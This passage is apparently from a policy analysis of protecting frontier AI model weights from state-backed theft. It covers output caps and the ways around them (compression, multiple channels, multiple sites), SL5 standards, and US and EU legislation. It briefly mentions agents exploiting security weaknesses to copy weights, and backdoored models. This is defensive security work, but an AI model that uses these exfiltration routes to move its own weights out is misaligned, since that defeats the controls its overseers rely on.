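A limit on outgoing data can work even after an attacker has beaten every other defence. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and stores each one in a single byte. The file is then one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. If the hardware lets out no more than 1 GB a day, a thief with full control of the machines inside needs 1,000 days to send the whole file, or about two years and nine months. In general:

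days needed = (parameters × bytes per parameter) ÷ (compression × channels × daily cap per channel)

A cap of 1 GB a day is about 93 kilobits per second, less than twice the speed of a dial-up modem. It still allows well over 100 million words of text a day, enough for a research group to get its results out. Copying out the model would take 1,000 days, far longer than the roughly one year RAND allows for an OC4 operation. An OC5 operation can last for years, but the model would probably be out of date by the time the whole file arrived.

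The figure depends heavily on what the thief can do.

| Situation | Time to remove the model |
|---|---|
| One byte per parameter, one channel at 1 GB a day | 1,000 days |
| Two bytes per parameter | 2,000 days |
| File compressed to half its size | 500 days |
| Ten channels, each with its own 1 GB cap | 100 days |
| Half-size file and ten channels | 50 days |
| Drive carried out of the building | Minutes or hours, once someone has copied the file |

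A thief can compress the file by storing each parameter less precisely, which makes the model somewhat worse. Compressing it to a quarter of its size would degrade the model further but cut the time needed to steal it to 250 days, which is within the reach of an OC4 operation. A developer should therefore base its cap on the smallest version of the model that a thief would still want. If that version is a quarter of the original size, the cap would have to be 250 megabytes a day for the theft to take 1,000 days.

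Extra channels help a thief only if each has its own data limit, so a single cap has to cover everything that leaves the protected area. The developer also has to account for the number of sites. If five data centres each hold a copy of a 1 TB model and each may send out 1 GB a day, a thief with access to all five could take a different fifth of the model from each and have all of it in 200 days.

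The calculation fails if someone carries the data out by hand, since a one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. The cap therefore depends on the device bans, searches and supervised access that RAND requires at the same levels.

An output limit is also much harder to use on a public service. If 100 million customers each receive 1,000 words a day, at about six bytes a word, the service sends out 600 GB daily. A limit high enough to allow that would also let a one-terabyte model out in under two days. Output limits therefore work well on a network that serves a few thousand researchers but poorly on a popular chatbot, which may explain the heated debate among RAND's experts. Some called the limits an incredibly useful tool with little effect on legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and severely harmful to it.

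A cap also does not prevent distillation, because the thief trains on the ordinary output that the developer means to release. It does not protect an algorithmic insight short enough to fit in a message, either.

### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force is trying to turn RAND's top security level, SL5, into requirements that engineers can build to. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, lists AI companies, chip makers, data centre operators and government among the participants. The task force aims to give American developers the option of activating SL5 within three to six months of deciding to.

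*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's preliminary draft, version 0.1. The group wants SL5 to be an option by 2028 or 2029. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), though this doesn't mean that they endorse the text.

The draft is written mainly for a company that is close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that such a company would get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. This assumption makes a network with no outside connections commercially conceivable, and the network they describe contains no publicly accessible systems. If the developer also served the same model to customers from an ordinary data centre, a thief could steal it from there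 instead.

The draft is an overlay on NIST's SP 800-53. It specifies 43 controls and control enhancements from ten of that catalogue's families, and for each one it adds guidance or fills in values that NIST leaves open. RAND lists far more for SL3, 262, because the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare. The full version will build on Impact Level 6, the US defence department's requirements for cloud providers that handle secret information. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online tool for selecting the controls, already starts from that level. It also offers optional overlays for developers who regard AI as an insider threat or who distrust their construction firms, along with two options still labelled "Placeholder".

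#### Weight enclaves inside a protected network

Thiergart and colleagues divide the developer's systems into two zones. The wider SL5 network is not connected to any outside network, but it can link several buildings, including offices where researchers work. Two encryption devices from different suppliers protect each link, so a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

The weight enclaves inside this network hold the protected models and every system that needs direct access to them, such as those for training and inference (running a finished model). Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may write code interactively there. Experiments that AI models design and run themselves take place in confined environments elsewhere in the network. Researchers can therefore try things quickly outside the enclaves without giving untested code access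 to the weights.

Each enclave has to fit inside a single facility, and its hardware limits how much data can leave. The draft doesn't specify the limit, because it depends on the model's size and the expected attacker. To save bandwidth, a developer could remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or combine results before sending them. The approach assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs people need, and Thiergart and colleagues say that a developer would need other controls if this stopped being true.

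Anything too large for the cap must travel on encrypted physical media. This could make it impossible to train one model across several sites, or force the company to carry a day's worth of updates between them by hand. Some staff will also routinely move large amounts of sensitive data out of the enclaves, which creates a tempting target for a foreign intelligence service. Thiergart and colleagues list distributed training among their main open questions.

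#### Buildings, chips and staff

The building requirements come largely from the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive information. Protected areas have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, no windows unless safety codes require them, and no wireless devices. People enter one at a time through a pair of interlocking doors. Racks in the weight enclaves need shielding that weakens electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billionfold reduction in power.

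The draft's chip requirements go beyond what vendors sell today. Each chip should keep its own secret identity key, encrypt its traffic with other chips, refuse unsigned code, and block the host computer from its memory even if an attacker controls that computer. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's processor for some of these protections, and that commercial suppliers leave physical attacks out of their threat models. They also worry about attacks that combine several permitted operations to leak data that no single operation would leak.

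Staff fall into five sensitivity levels according to their access. Everyone completes a disclosure form modelled on the questionnaire for US security clearances, and the company rescreens them every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. At the third level, employees report foreign contacts. At the fourth they give notice of travel, and at the fifth they accept restrictions after they leave the company. Only people at the top level may enter a protected area without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

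A private company can't investigate its employees as a government can. Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but leave open whether it is enough against a top-priority state operation. They raise a similar doubt about the buildings, which the company's own security chief would certify. If the developer assesses its own security, the levels lose some of the independence that made them attractive.

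#### Why the slowest work comes first

A company can tighten its password rules in a week, but other protections take years. Chip makers have to design security features into a chip before they send it to be manufactured, and customers have little influence after that point. Shielded buildings and a vetted workforce also take years. If a developer starts on these protections only when a model is plainly worth a billion-dollar operation, it will be far too late.

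The draft's choice of long-lead items follows from this and is the most persuasive part of the plan. The developer can order chips and design its next building with SL5 in mind now, and postpone the more disruptive rules.

Some problems may not be solved in time, however much a company spends. The draft requires developers to hold all outside data in a separate area and screen it for poisoned material and other attacks before using it. Yet Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available detection can't stop a sophisticated adversary. They also don't know whether chips that meet their requirements will be available when developers need them.

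### A data centre with fewer functions

RAND's August 2026 design for a secure inference data centre takes another approach. The facility would do little besides run finished models at SL5, so the design can leave out many of the features that make ordinary data centres hard to protect.

The design splits the system into strictly separated parts, so that an intruder in one doesn't automatically reach the weights in another. Data diodes, which physically let data travel in only one direction, control the traffic. Where information has to cross between parts, it follows formally verified protocols, which the designers have mathematically proved to behave as specified. Such proofs become very difficult for large, changing systems, so RAND insists on a small set of purpose-built features.

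This design makes the centre less flexible. It has limited connections to the outside, its software is fixed, and few people can get in to work on the machines, so a company that updates its products every week could hardly run them there. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

In 2024 RAND said that SL5 was not yet possible, but it now says that such a centre could be built today with proven technology. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one covered developers' much broader needs, including services for the public. RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping, so its confidence is based on the individual technologies rather than on attacks against a working facility.

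Others have also concluded that data centres that train frontier models need their own rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats them as a distinct class of infrastructure because so much value is concentrated in them, and it includes capable states in the threat model. NIST's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (July 2026) compares AI data centres with older supercomputing systems and gives basic recommendations. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, the draft carries out a White House request for standards for high-security AI data centres but is voluntary for private companies. The draft is an early step towards an official counterpart to RAND's levels.

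### A national effort

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, doubts that companies will reach SL5 alone. He proposes that the White House coordinate a two- to three-year programme across the defence, energy and commerce departments, the intelligence agencies and others. One of his reasons is that the market underinvests in security, which is also the main argument for compulsory rules.

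Much of the programme would give companies things they can't easily buy. The US government has been reluctant to share some of its technology for protecting hardware against tampering, and Nevo wants it to license or release more. DARPA, the defence department's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure software and prove that it works correctly. A leading developer's code can run to billions of lines, far too many for people to review by hand. Other agencies would help screen employees, and Nevo cites the rules for the nuclear industry as a precedent for any changes to employment law.

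The government would also test the resulting security. Every quarter, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems as a foreign intelligence service would, using zero-days, break-ins and deception. Ordinary security firms can't reproduce such attacks. The exercises would provide evidence that RAND's experts lacked when they disagreed about whether SL4 and SL5 would work.

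For the buildings, Nevo proposes starting with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. A pilot site could also house a model in an emergency, if it turned out after training to need much stronger protection. Full-scale facilities would follow at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them through partnerships like those at the energy department's national laboratories.

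Nevo and the SL5 Task Force both present their plans as a way to make SL5 available as an option. Nevo argues that developing the tools doesn't in itself slow AI research, and that the country could decide later whether to use them. This makes the proposal much easier to support than an immediate move to SL5, whose cost and effect on research many people dispute. But the option is valuable only if someone uses it in time. Activating SL5 would take up to six months even after the preparation, and a developer can't recall weights that a foreign intelligence service has already copied. The company or the government would therefore have to decide before the model was finished, when they would know least about what it could do.

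## The case for compulsory security requirements

The plans for SL5 leave adoption voluntary. Supporters of compulsory rules expect a developer with that choice to buy too little security, even if its managers are honest and understand the threat. Their argument is economic and would apply equally to a chemical plant or a bank.

### Who pays for a stolen model

A company deciding how much to spend on security weighs the expense against what it would lose in a theft. A frontier developer would lose some sales, part of its lead over rivals and some of its reputation, but other people would bear the rest of the harm. A state could use a stolen model to attack another country's hospitals or government networks, and most of the victims would be neither customers nor shareholders of the developer. Their losses, which economists call an externality, don't appear in the developer's accounts.

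Competition makes the problem worse. Security work takes engineers away from research and slows the people who remain, so a careful developer may release its model a month after a careless one.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion, and the developer can choose among four levels of security.

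| Security (invented figures) | Price | Chance of theft | Expected cost to the developer | Expected cost to everyone, developer included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 50% | $1.0 billion | $11.0 billion |
| Basic | $0.1 billion | 30% | $0.7 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Strong | $1.1 billion | 10% | $1.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Extreme | $5.0 billion | 5% | $5.1 billion | $6.1 billion |

Each expected cost is the price of the security plus the chance of theft times the loss. The developer's expected cost is lowest with basic security, but society's is lowest with strong security. Moving from basic to strong security costs another $1 billion and reduces expected losses by $400 million for the developer and by $4.4 billion for society as a whole, including the developer.

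If strong security also delays each model and rivals take $700 million of sales as a result, the developer's expected cost rises to $2 billion, almost three times that of basic security. The public doesn't lose that $700 million, because the customers buy from someone else. A rule that binds every rival removes this penalty, since nobody gains a head start. But the developer would still prefer basic security at $0.7 billion to strong security at $1.3 billion, so fair competition alone would not lead it to choose strong security.

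The case for a rule depends heavily on how much a theft would cost outsiders. With these figures, strong security is worth its price to society only if that loss exceeds $3 billion. Below that, a rule would waste money because the developer's own choice is already the right one. Above $76 billion, even extreme security is worth its price. Nobody has a good estimate of the actual loss, which depends on what the model can do, what the thief does with it and how soon someone else releases an equally capable model.

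Some of the harm from stolen weights is a transfer rather than a net loss. If a foreign company uses them to sell a cheap service, the developer loses but the service's customers gain. The externality argument is therefore strongest for models that could help someone attack large numbers of people, and much weaker for a model that is just better at office work.

A government could instead make developers pay for the harm caused by a stolen model. This would work badly when the thief is a foreign intelligence service. The developer might not notice the theft for years, investigators might never prove that a particular attack relied on the stolen model, and the damages could exceed what the company could pay. A company that doesn't expect to pay for the harm has little reason to spend money preventing it. Letting System Operators match their protection to their own risk tolerance, as EN 304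 223 does, also fails to account for the public's losses.

### Rules that harden too early, or suit the wrong people

Critics reply that governments know too little to write good rules yet. Even RAND's experts disagreed about how much the higher security levels would achieve. A detailed law from early 2024 would have had to leave out confidential computing or require it before it was ready. Companies would then have spent money meeting outdated requirements while their attackers changed their methods.

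The other danger is that large developers shape the rules to suit themselves. They know the most about frontier security, so officials will ask for their help. They could push for requirements that smaller rivals can't afford, or for weak ones that describe what they already do. Weak rules seem more likely, because strong ones would cost the largest developers the most and leave them less to advertise about their own security.

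The best way to avoid fixing security requirements too early is to put the duty in a statute and the technical detail in regulations that an agency can revise. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main federal bill on frontier AI, takes this approach. Under the bill, a Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and review them at least once a year. Regulations can also set a goal, such as stopping attackers of a given capability, and let companies propose how to meet it.

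Legislators can protect small companies by limiting the rules to developers that spend a great deal. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that a June draft covered developers with revenues above $500 million. The July bill puts its main duties on those with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The July thresholds are a better way to decide which developers must guard against theft, because a young company can train a very valuable model before earning much revenue.

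Regulatory capture is harder to prevent. Each annual review gives companies a chance to weaken the rules, and an agency needs skilled staff to resist them. The bill at least bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other.

A national rule also doesn't bind foreign rivals, so a developer delayed by security work could still lose ground to them. But a developer that skips security to stay ahead of a foreign rival may lose its lead anyway if that rival's government steals the model. Defence contractors and electricity companies already work under compulsory security rules, so some of these objections can be checked against their experience.

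### What the EU requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for those models and their physical infrastructure. This duty took effect in August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that breach it up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

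"Adequate" is as vague as "proportionate", but the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) makes it more specific. Independent experts drafted the code with the Commission's support. Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing the code or by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused but is still subject to the Act.

Each signatory must set a security goal that specifies which attackers it intends to keep out. The goal must cover insiders, non-state outside attackers, and any others the company expects, given what its models can do now and may do soon. The code doesn't list states. A company must plan for an attack by a foreign intelligence service if it expects one, but it makes that forecast itself. The March 2025 draft asked for at least RAND's SL3, which is not designed to stop states, and the final text drops that benchmark.

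The code is still much firmer than EN 304 223. For unreleased weights, it lists measures such as a register of the devices that hold them, encryption, and background checks on people with access. A signatory may replace a listed measure only with another that achieves the same objective. The code also exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, which makes sense because stealing them would do little additional harm.

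The Commission's AI Office receives the companies' safety frameworks and reports on their models. It can also demand documents and evaluate models itself, but these powers don't amount to routine inspection of the buildings and networks that hold the weights. A state attacker would look for mistakes that rarely appear in a company's own account of its security.

### California, New York and Illinois

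California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework explaining, among other things, how they will "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The law sets no minimum standard for that security, so a company that accurately described modest protections and kept to them would comply.

The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law doesn't require an outside audit. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, unauthorised access to weights or their removal counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A foreign service could copy a model and use it quietly for research at home without triggering that clause. This is a serious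 gap because a competent intelligence service would aim for quiet theft.

New York's RAISE Act, as first introduced, defined safety incidents more broadly. The text published by the New York State Senate counted theft of model weights as an incident if it provided clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The bill also required a developer's safety protocol to be specific enough for a third party to tell whether the developer had followed it.

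Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the act closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it, giving New York a dedicated supervisor that California lacks. The office will be useful against theft only if it has security specialists who can question what developers tell it.

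According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, Illinois passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before the June draft of the federal legislation appeared. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, groups SB 315 with SB 53 and RAISE as closely related laws. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the federal bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Their July version would stop states from imposing new risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting duties on frontier developers.

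### The June order and the September accord

The federal government has so far avoided compulsory rules. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, makes it US policy to protect "American ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries", but it does not require developers to protect their weights.

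The order's section on frontier models is about testing. The director of the NSA uses a classified process to decide which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to need special attention. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order also rules out using this section to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

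Much of the rest of the order is about defending government systems and critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The order mentions insider risk only in its conditions for the access developers give the government, alongside confidentiality and cybersecurity. These conditions could keep a model from leaking through a federal agency, but they would not protect the developer's own data centres.

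Officials had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. More than a month after that deadline, a coalition was still asking Trump to publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected to the government running the process in secret. Some secrecy about model tests is reasonable, but secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the framework includes any useful security commitments.

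On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

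The accord mainly covers how companies supervise themselves. Internal controls could include protections against theft, and an auditor could test them. But an auditor needs a standard to test against, and a company that chooses its own can choose one it already meets. Signatories also still have an incentive to underspend on security, because they face no legal penalty for doing so.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

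The FRONTIER Act would make some of these commitments enforceable. It would require large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that covers "Cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The wording is very close to California's.

The main difference is that a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days. Those requirements would have to address the security of weights, but the bill doesn't specify how strict they must be. The Under Secretary might only require companies to discuss weight security, or might try to require protection against a particular grade of attacker. A developer facing the stricter version could argue in court that the Under Secretary's power covers what a framework must contain, not how the developer's data centres must work. If Congress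 wants to require a minimum level of security, it should say so more clearly in the bill.

An outside auditor with access to each large developer's records, staff and systems would check every year whether the developer had followed its framework. The developer would then publish a summary and a redacted report. This audit would be a much stronger check than anything in SB 53, but a developer could still pass by faithfully following a weak framework.

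A licensed verification organisation would also review the largest developers, defined as those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. It would report at least every six months on whether their frameworks and risk controls were adequate, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its "catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

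That definition would cover a theft that could give dangerous actors a model capable of helping with weapons, but probably not one that only saved a foreign state two years of research. It therefore covers the public harms that most clearly justify regulation, but it could miss much of what worries national security officials.

The bill would close California's reporting gap by treating any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone was hurt. The developer would have to report it within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. A prompt report could help the government limit the damage and warn other developers, although it couldn't recover stolen weights.

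A developer that breaks these rules could face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. In the invented example, a developer that stays with basic security instead of buying strong security saves $600 million, even without counting the sales lost to rivals. A year of maximum fines for one violation would total $365 million, which might not change the developer's decision. The attorney general's power to seek a court order could therefore matter more.

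### Bills on testing, distillation and guidance

The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Reps. Josh Gottheimer (D-NJ) and Mike Lawler (R-NY), would make government testing compulsory. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before release. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

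This would be compulsory, but it addresses dangerous capabilities rather than theft. It would also come late, when a thief could already have taken the finished weights. If a test found a model unusually dangerous, the result could still lead its developer to improve security before more people gained access.

The AI Cyber Defense Act would address one form of theft. Reps. Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, introduced it on 22 October. As MeriTalk describes it, NIST would work with industry to define distillation attacks and write standards for detecting and preventing them. NIST would have to start talking to companies within 180 days and publish the standards within a year of finishing them, but it would have no deadline for writing them. Developers would not have to adopt the standards, and the bill's model protection standards cover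 copying a model through its outputs, not theft of its weights.

Other proposals would produce advice or information. The bipartisan Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act would have the NSA write security guidance, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*. PYMNTS reported that the guidance would cover model weights, insider threats and counterintelligence. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to examine how well developers protect their weights, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Such an audit would be a sensible first step for legislators who don't yet know what to require.

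A 2024 Senate bill took a more direct approach, with a section on "Cybersecurity standards for covered frontier artificial intelligence model developers" and another on enforcement and penalties, but it never became law.

### After the November elections

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Democrats take control in January. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses with the old Congress, and its supporters have to reintroduce it.

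The FRONTIER Act is the bill most likely to return in a different form. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought parts of the wider AI package could reach a House vote in December. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that by the end of November Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. Her version would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

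Trahan's approach would also let stronger state laws survive, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains. California could then adopt tougher requirements without waiting for Congress. CCIA, which represents technology companies, has pressed for one national standard. A single rulebook would lower its members' compliance costs, but a weak federal law that overrode the states would also limit how much security anyone could demand. One difficulty with Trahan's approach, raised in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), is who would decide whether a state law is "more protective".

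A Democratic majority doesn't guarantee compulsory security requirements. Trump's June order rejected mandatory licensing, and overriding a veto would take many Republican votes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan legislation but describes its scope and timing as uncertain. The proposals it surveys include prompt incident reports from Senator Maria Cantwell, NIST-led testing from Senator Mark Warner, and independently verified safety standards backed by fines from Representative-elect Scott Wiener. Wiener's proposal comes closest to a duty to protect models, though its standards would have to cover theft explicitly.

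As of 29 November, Trahan had released only a summary of her new version. In the full text, the most important provision for preventing model theft will be the Under Secretary's power to set minimum requirements. If that power covers how strong a developer's security must be, as well as what its framework must contain, the government could require protection against state attackers without another act of Congress.

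## The case for relying on intelligence agencies

A Commerce Department official who could set minimum requirements for model security would still have to decide what to require. Intelligence agencies hold much of the best evidence for that decision, because they watch foreign intelligence services and carry out similar operations themselves. Supporters of relying on the agencies accept that public standards can cover ordinary security, but they want the NSA, the FBI and allied agencies to provide warnings, advice and tests for the few companies that foreign states most want to steal from.

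### What a public standard has to leave out

Suppose the NSA broke into a foreign service's servers and learned that the service was entering data centres through the maintenance software of one make of cooling system. A published rule about that software would protect every data centre that followed it. But the foreign service would read the rule, realise that someone had discovered its method, and start looking for the leak. The NSA might block this operation but lose the access that would have revealed many later ones.

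Open drafting adds to the difficulty because drafters can include only what their governments are willing to make public. Companies from many countries take part in ETSI's work, national bodies vote on the result, and NIST invites anyone to comment on its drafts.

The gaps in EN 304 223 probably don't come from ignorance of state methods. The NCSC, which co-wrote the 2023 guidelines behind the standard, is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the NSA was a partner in them. Both agencies know a great deal about espionage, but the guidelines were meant for a general audience.

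An agency can sometimes improve a public standard without giving its reasons. In the 1970s IBM consulted the NSA while designing the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that the US government adopted for unclassified data. Outside researchers distrusted parts of the design because nobody would explain them. Around 1990 the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful method of attack that the cipher resisted unusually well. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, revealed in 1994 that his team had known the method since 1974 and kept it secret after discussions with the NSA.

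Protection against eavesdroppers who read the signals equipment gives off, often called TEMPEST, separates the public and secret parts more formally. NATO has three levels of protection, which assume a listener in the next room, about 20 metres away, or about 100 metres away. These levels are public, so a buyer can specify one in a contract. Governments classify the permitted signal strengths because they would help a listener work out how sensitive a receiver needs to be. Approved laboratories do the testing.

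A standard for frontier developers could copy this arrangement. Its public text would require a data centre to withstand OC4 attackers, and assessors with security clearances would test it using a restricted list of methods. However, an AI company's certificate would go out of date much faster, because the company changes its software every week, while a certified machine keeps the same circuits for years.

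TEMPEST also shows how secrecy can leave outsiders exposed. In 1985 the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed that cheap equipment could reconstruct the picture on a computer screen from outside the building. Governments had worked on the problem for decades, but many people outside government still thought this kind of eavesdropping required very sophisticated equipment.

Even some critics of secrecy want the state more closely involved. Arnold (2025), who has written extensively about the harms of excessive government secrecy, argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that disclosure rules won't stop Chinese intelligence and that the country should treat the leading developers as strategic national assets. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* says the main danger lies in models that companies use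 internally and haven't released. A thief would gain the most from those models because the public has no access to them.

But the argument can overstate how much has to stay secret. In October the NSA (2026) joined the FBI and others in a public advisory on the methods of hackers linked to the Chinese government. RAND's list of 38 routes to model weights, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, is also public. According to Mondaq, NIST's draft on AI data centres includes a public analysis of threats and security gaps. A developer could build most of the defences for SL4 using public information. Agencies are harder to replace as a source of current information, such as which company a foreign intelligence service is targeting this month and which unpublished flaw it is using.

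### What the agencies have published

The NSA took an early interest in securing AI models. SecurityWeek reported in 2023 that an NSA study had identified protecting them from theft and sabotage as a major national security challenge. The agency set up its AI Security Center that September.

In April 2024 the centre published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*. The NSA intended it for owners of national security systems and for defence companies that run AI systems built by someone else. The guidance doesn't rank attackers by capability, but it gives fairly specific advice on model weights. It tells operators to harden the interfaces that give access to the weights, isolate their storage, and protect the hardware against leaks through stray signals where feasible. This advice is firmer than the single sentence on weights in EN 304 223, but it is voluntary and was not written mainly for frontier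 developers.

The centre planned further guidance on subjects including data security and model security, according to Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems*. *AI Data Security* followed in May 2025, with advice for organisations that train or operate AI systems. It covers unreliable data suppliers, deliberate poisoning, and data that gradually stops matching the real world. It focuses on attackers who tamper with data, so it is much more useful against sabotage than against theft of a finished model.

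The NSA's guidance in 2026 was broader. In March it issued advice on the AI supply chain, which covers data, models, software, hardware and outside services (CADE, *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*). In May it issued guidance on the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI systems to other software. *NSA Urges Stronger Security Measures for Model Context Protocol Deployments* (Jamison, 2026) lists misuse of AI agents and misplaced trust between connected systems among the risks. Both documents could help a frontier developer close some routes into its network, but they are for anyone who builds or uses AI systems.

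The October document was much closer to what a frontier developer needs. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents with little human supervision. Under these practices, developers should restrict each agent's network access, route necessary traffic through a monitored gateway, and pay "particular attention" to channels through which someone or something could copy the weights. They should also expect agents to often find and exploit weaknesses in their security.

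In that document, however, the adversary is the developer's own AI. It covers incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. If a foreign service hides a back door in a model and uses it to direct the model's actions, those actions count as instructed and fall outside the definition. A spy copying weights through an unguarded channel would also fall outside it, as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The same gateway could stop both the spy and the agent, but the practices don't cover recruited employees, corrupt suppliers or burglars.

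The September advisory on distillation did address frontier developers about foreign adversaries, but it covered copying a model through its outputs. None of these publications describes how a developer can keep an OC4 or OC5 operation away from its weights. The NSA centre's mission helps explain this. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the centre's page under its new name, includes theft in its definition of security. But the centre's stated mission is to promote secure AI within national security systems and the defence industry, and a commercial developer's training cluster doesn't obviously belong to either.

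British agencies have also warned developers. At Stanford in 2023, MI5's director Ken McCallum told technology leaders that they were of geopolitical interest even if they took no interest in geopolitics, according to *Sa u kushton spiunazhi gjigantëve të teknologjisë?* in the Albanian outlet Albeu. The NCSC's main advice to AI developers is in the 2023 guidelines and the code that became EN 304 223. DSIT's AI Security Institute mainly studies what models can do and how well their safeguards work. Its tests can help a developer judge which model a foreign service would most want, but not whether that service could breach the developer's systems.

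### Section 6601: an order to write the missing guidance

Congress has told the NSA to fill this gap. The US Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, became law on 18 December 2025. It directs the NSA to develop guidance to defend AI technologies against "technology theft by nation-state adversaries". The NSA's director must do three things in writing it:

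- identify vulnerabilities in advanced AI, concentrating on the particular difficulties of protecting it from theft or sabotage by states
- identify the parts of the supply chain and development process that would help a hostile state advance its own AI or compromise someone else's
- identify strategies for preventing, detecting and recovering from state cyberattacks

The second task is broad enough to include algorithmic insights, since stealing a training method would help a state's own AI programme. All three tasks concern states, so the guidance would start from state attackers, which EN 304 223 never identifies.

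Section 6601 also widens the NSA centre's job. The law the US Congress passed a year earlier told the centre to counter attacks on AI systems and promote secure AI among national security users and defence companies, and gave the NSA 90 days to set the centre up. Section 6601 has no deadline. The director "shall publish" the guidance and may update it "from time to time", so a director who took several years could still claim to be complying.

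The director also decides who sees the guidance. The NSA may share it with government agencies, researchers and companies "at unclassified or classified levels". A classified version could give far more detail on the methods states now use, but only people with clearances could read it. Outside experts may voluntarily help draft the guidance, and the NSA may lend them computing resources for work on model safety and security.

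Nearly a year after the law passed, the NSA does not appear to have published the guidance. The NSA's list of its AI news, which ends in June 2026, doesn't include it. That is weak evidence, because the list also omits the agency's supply chain guidance from March and its advice on the Model Context Protocol from May. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic already have a classified version or the NSA hasn't started.

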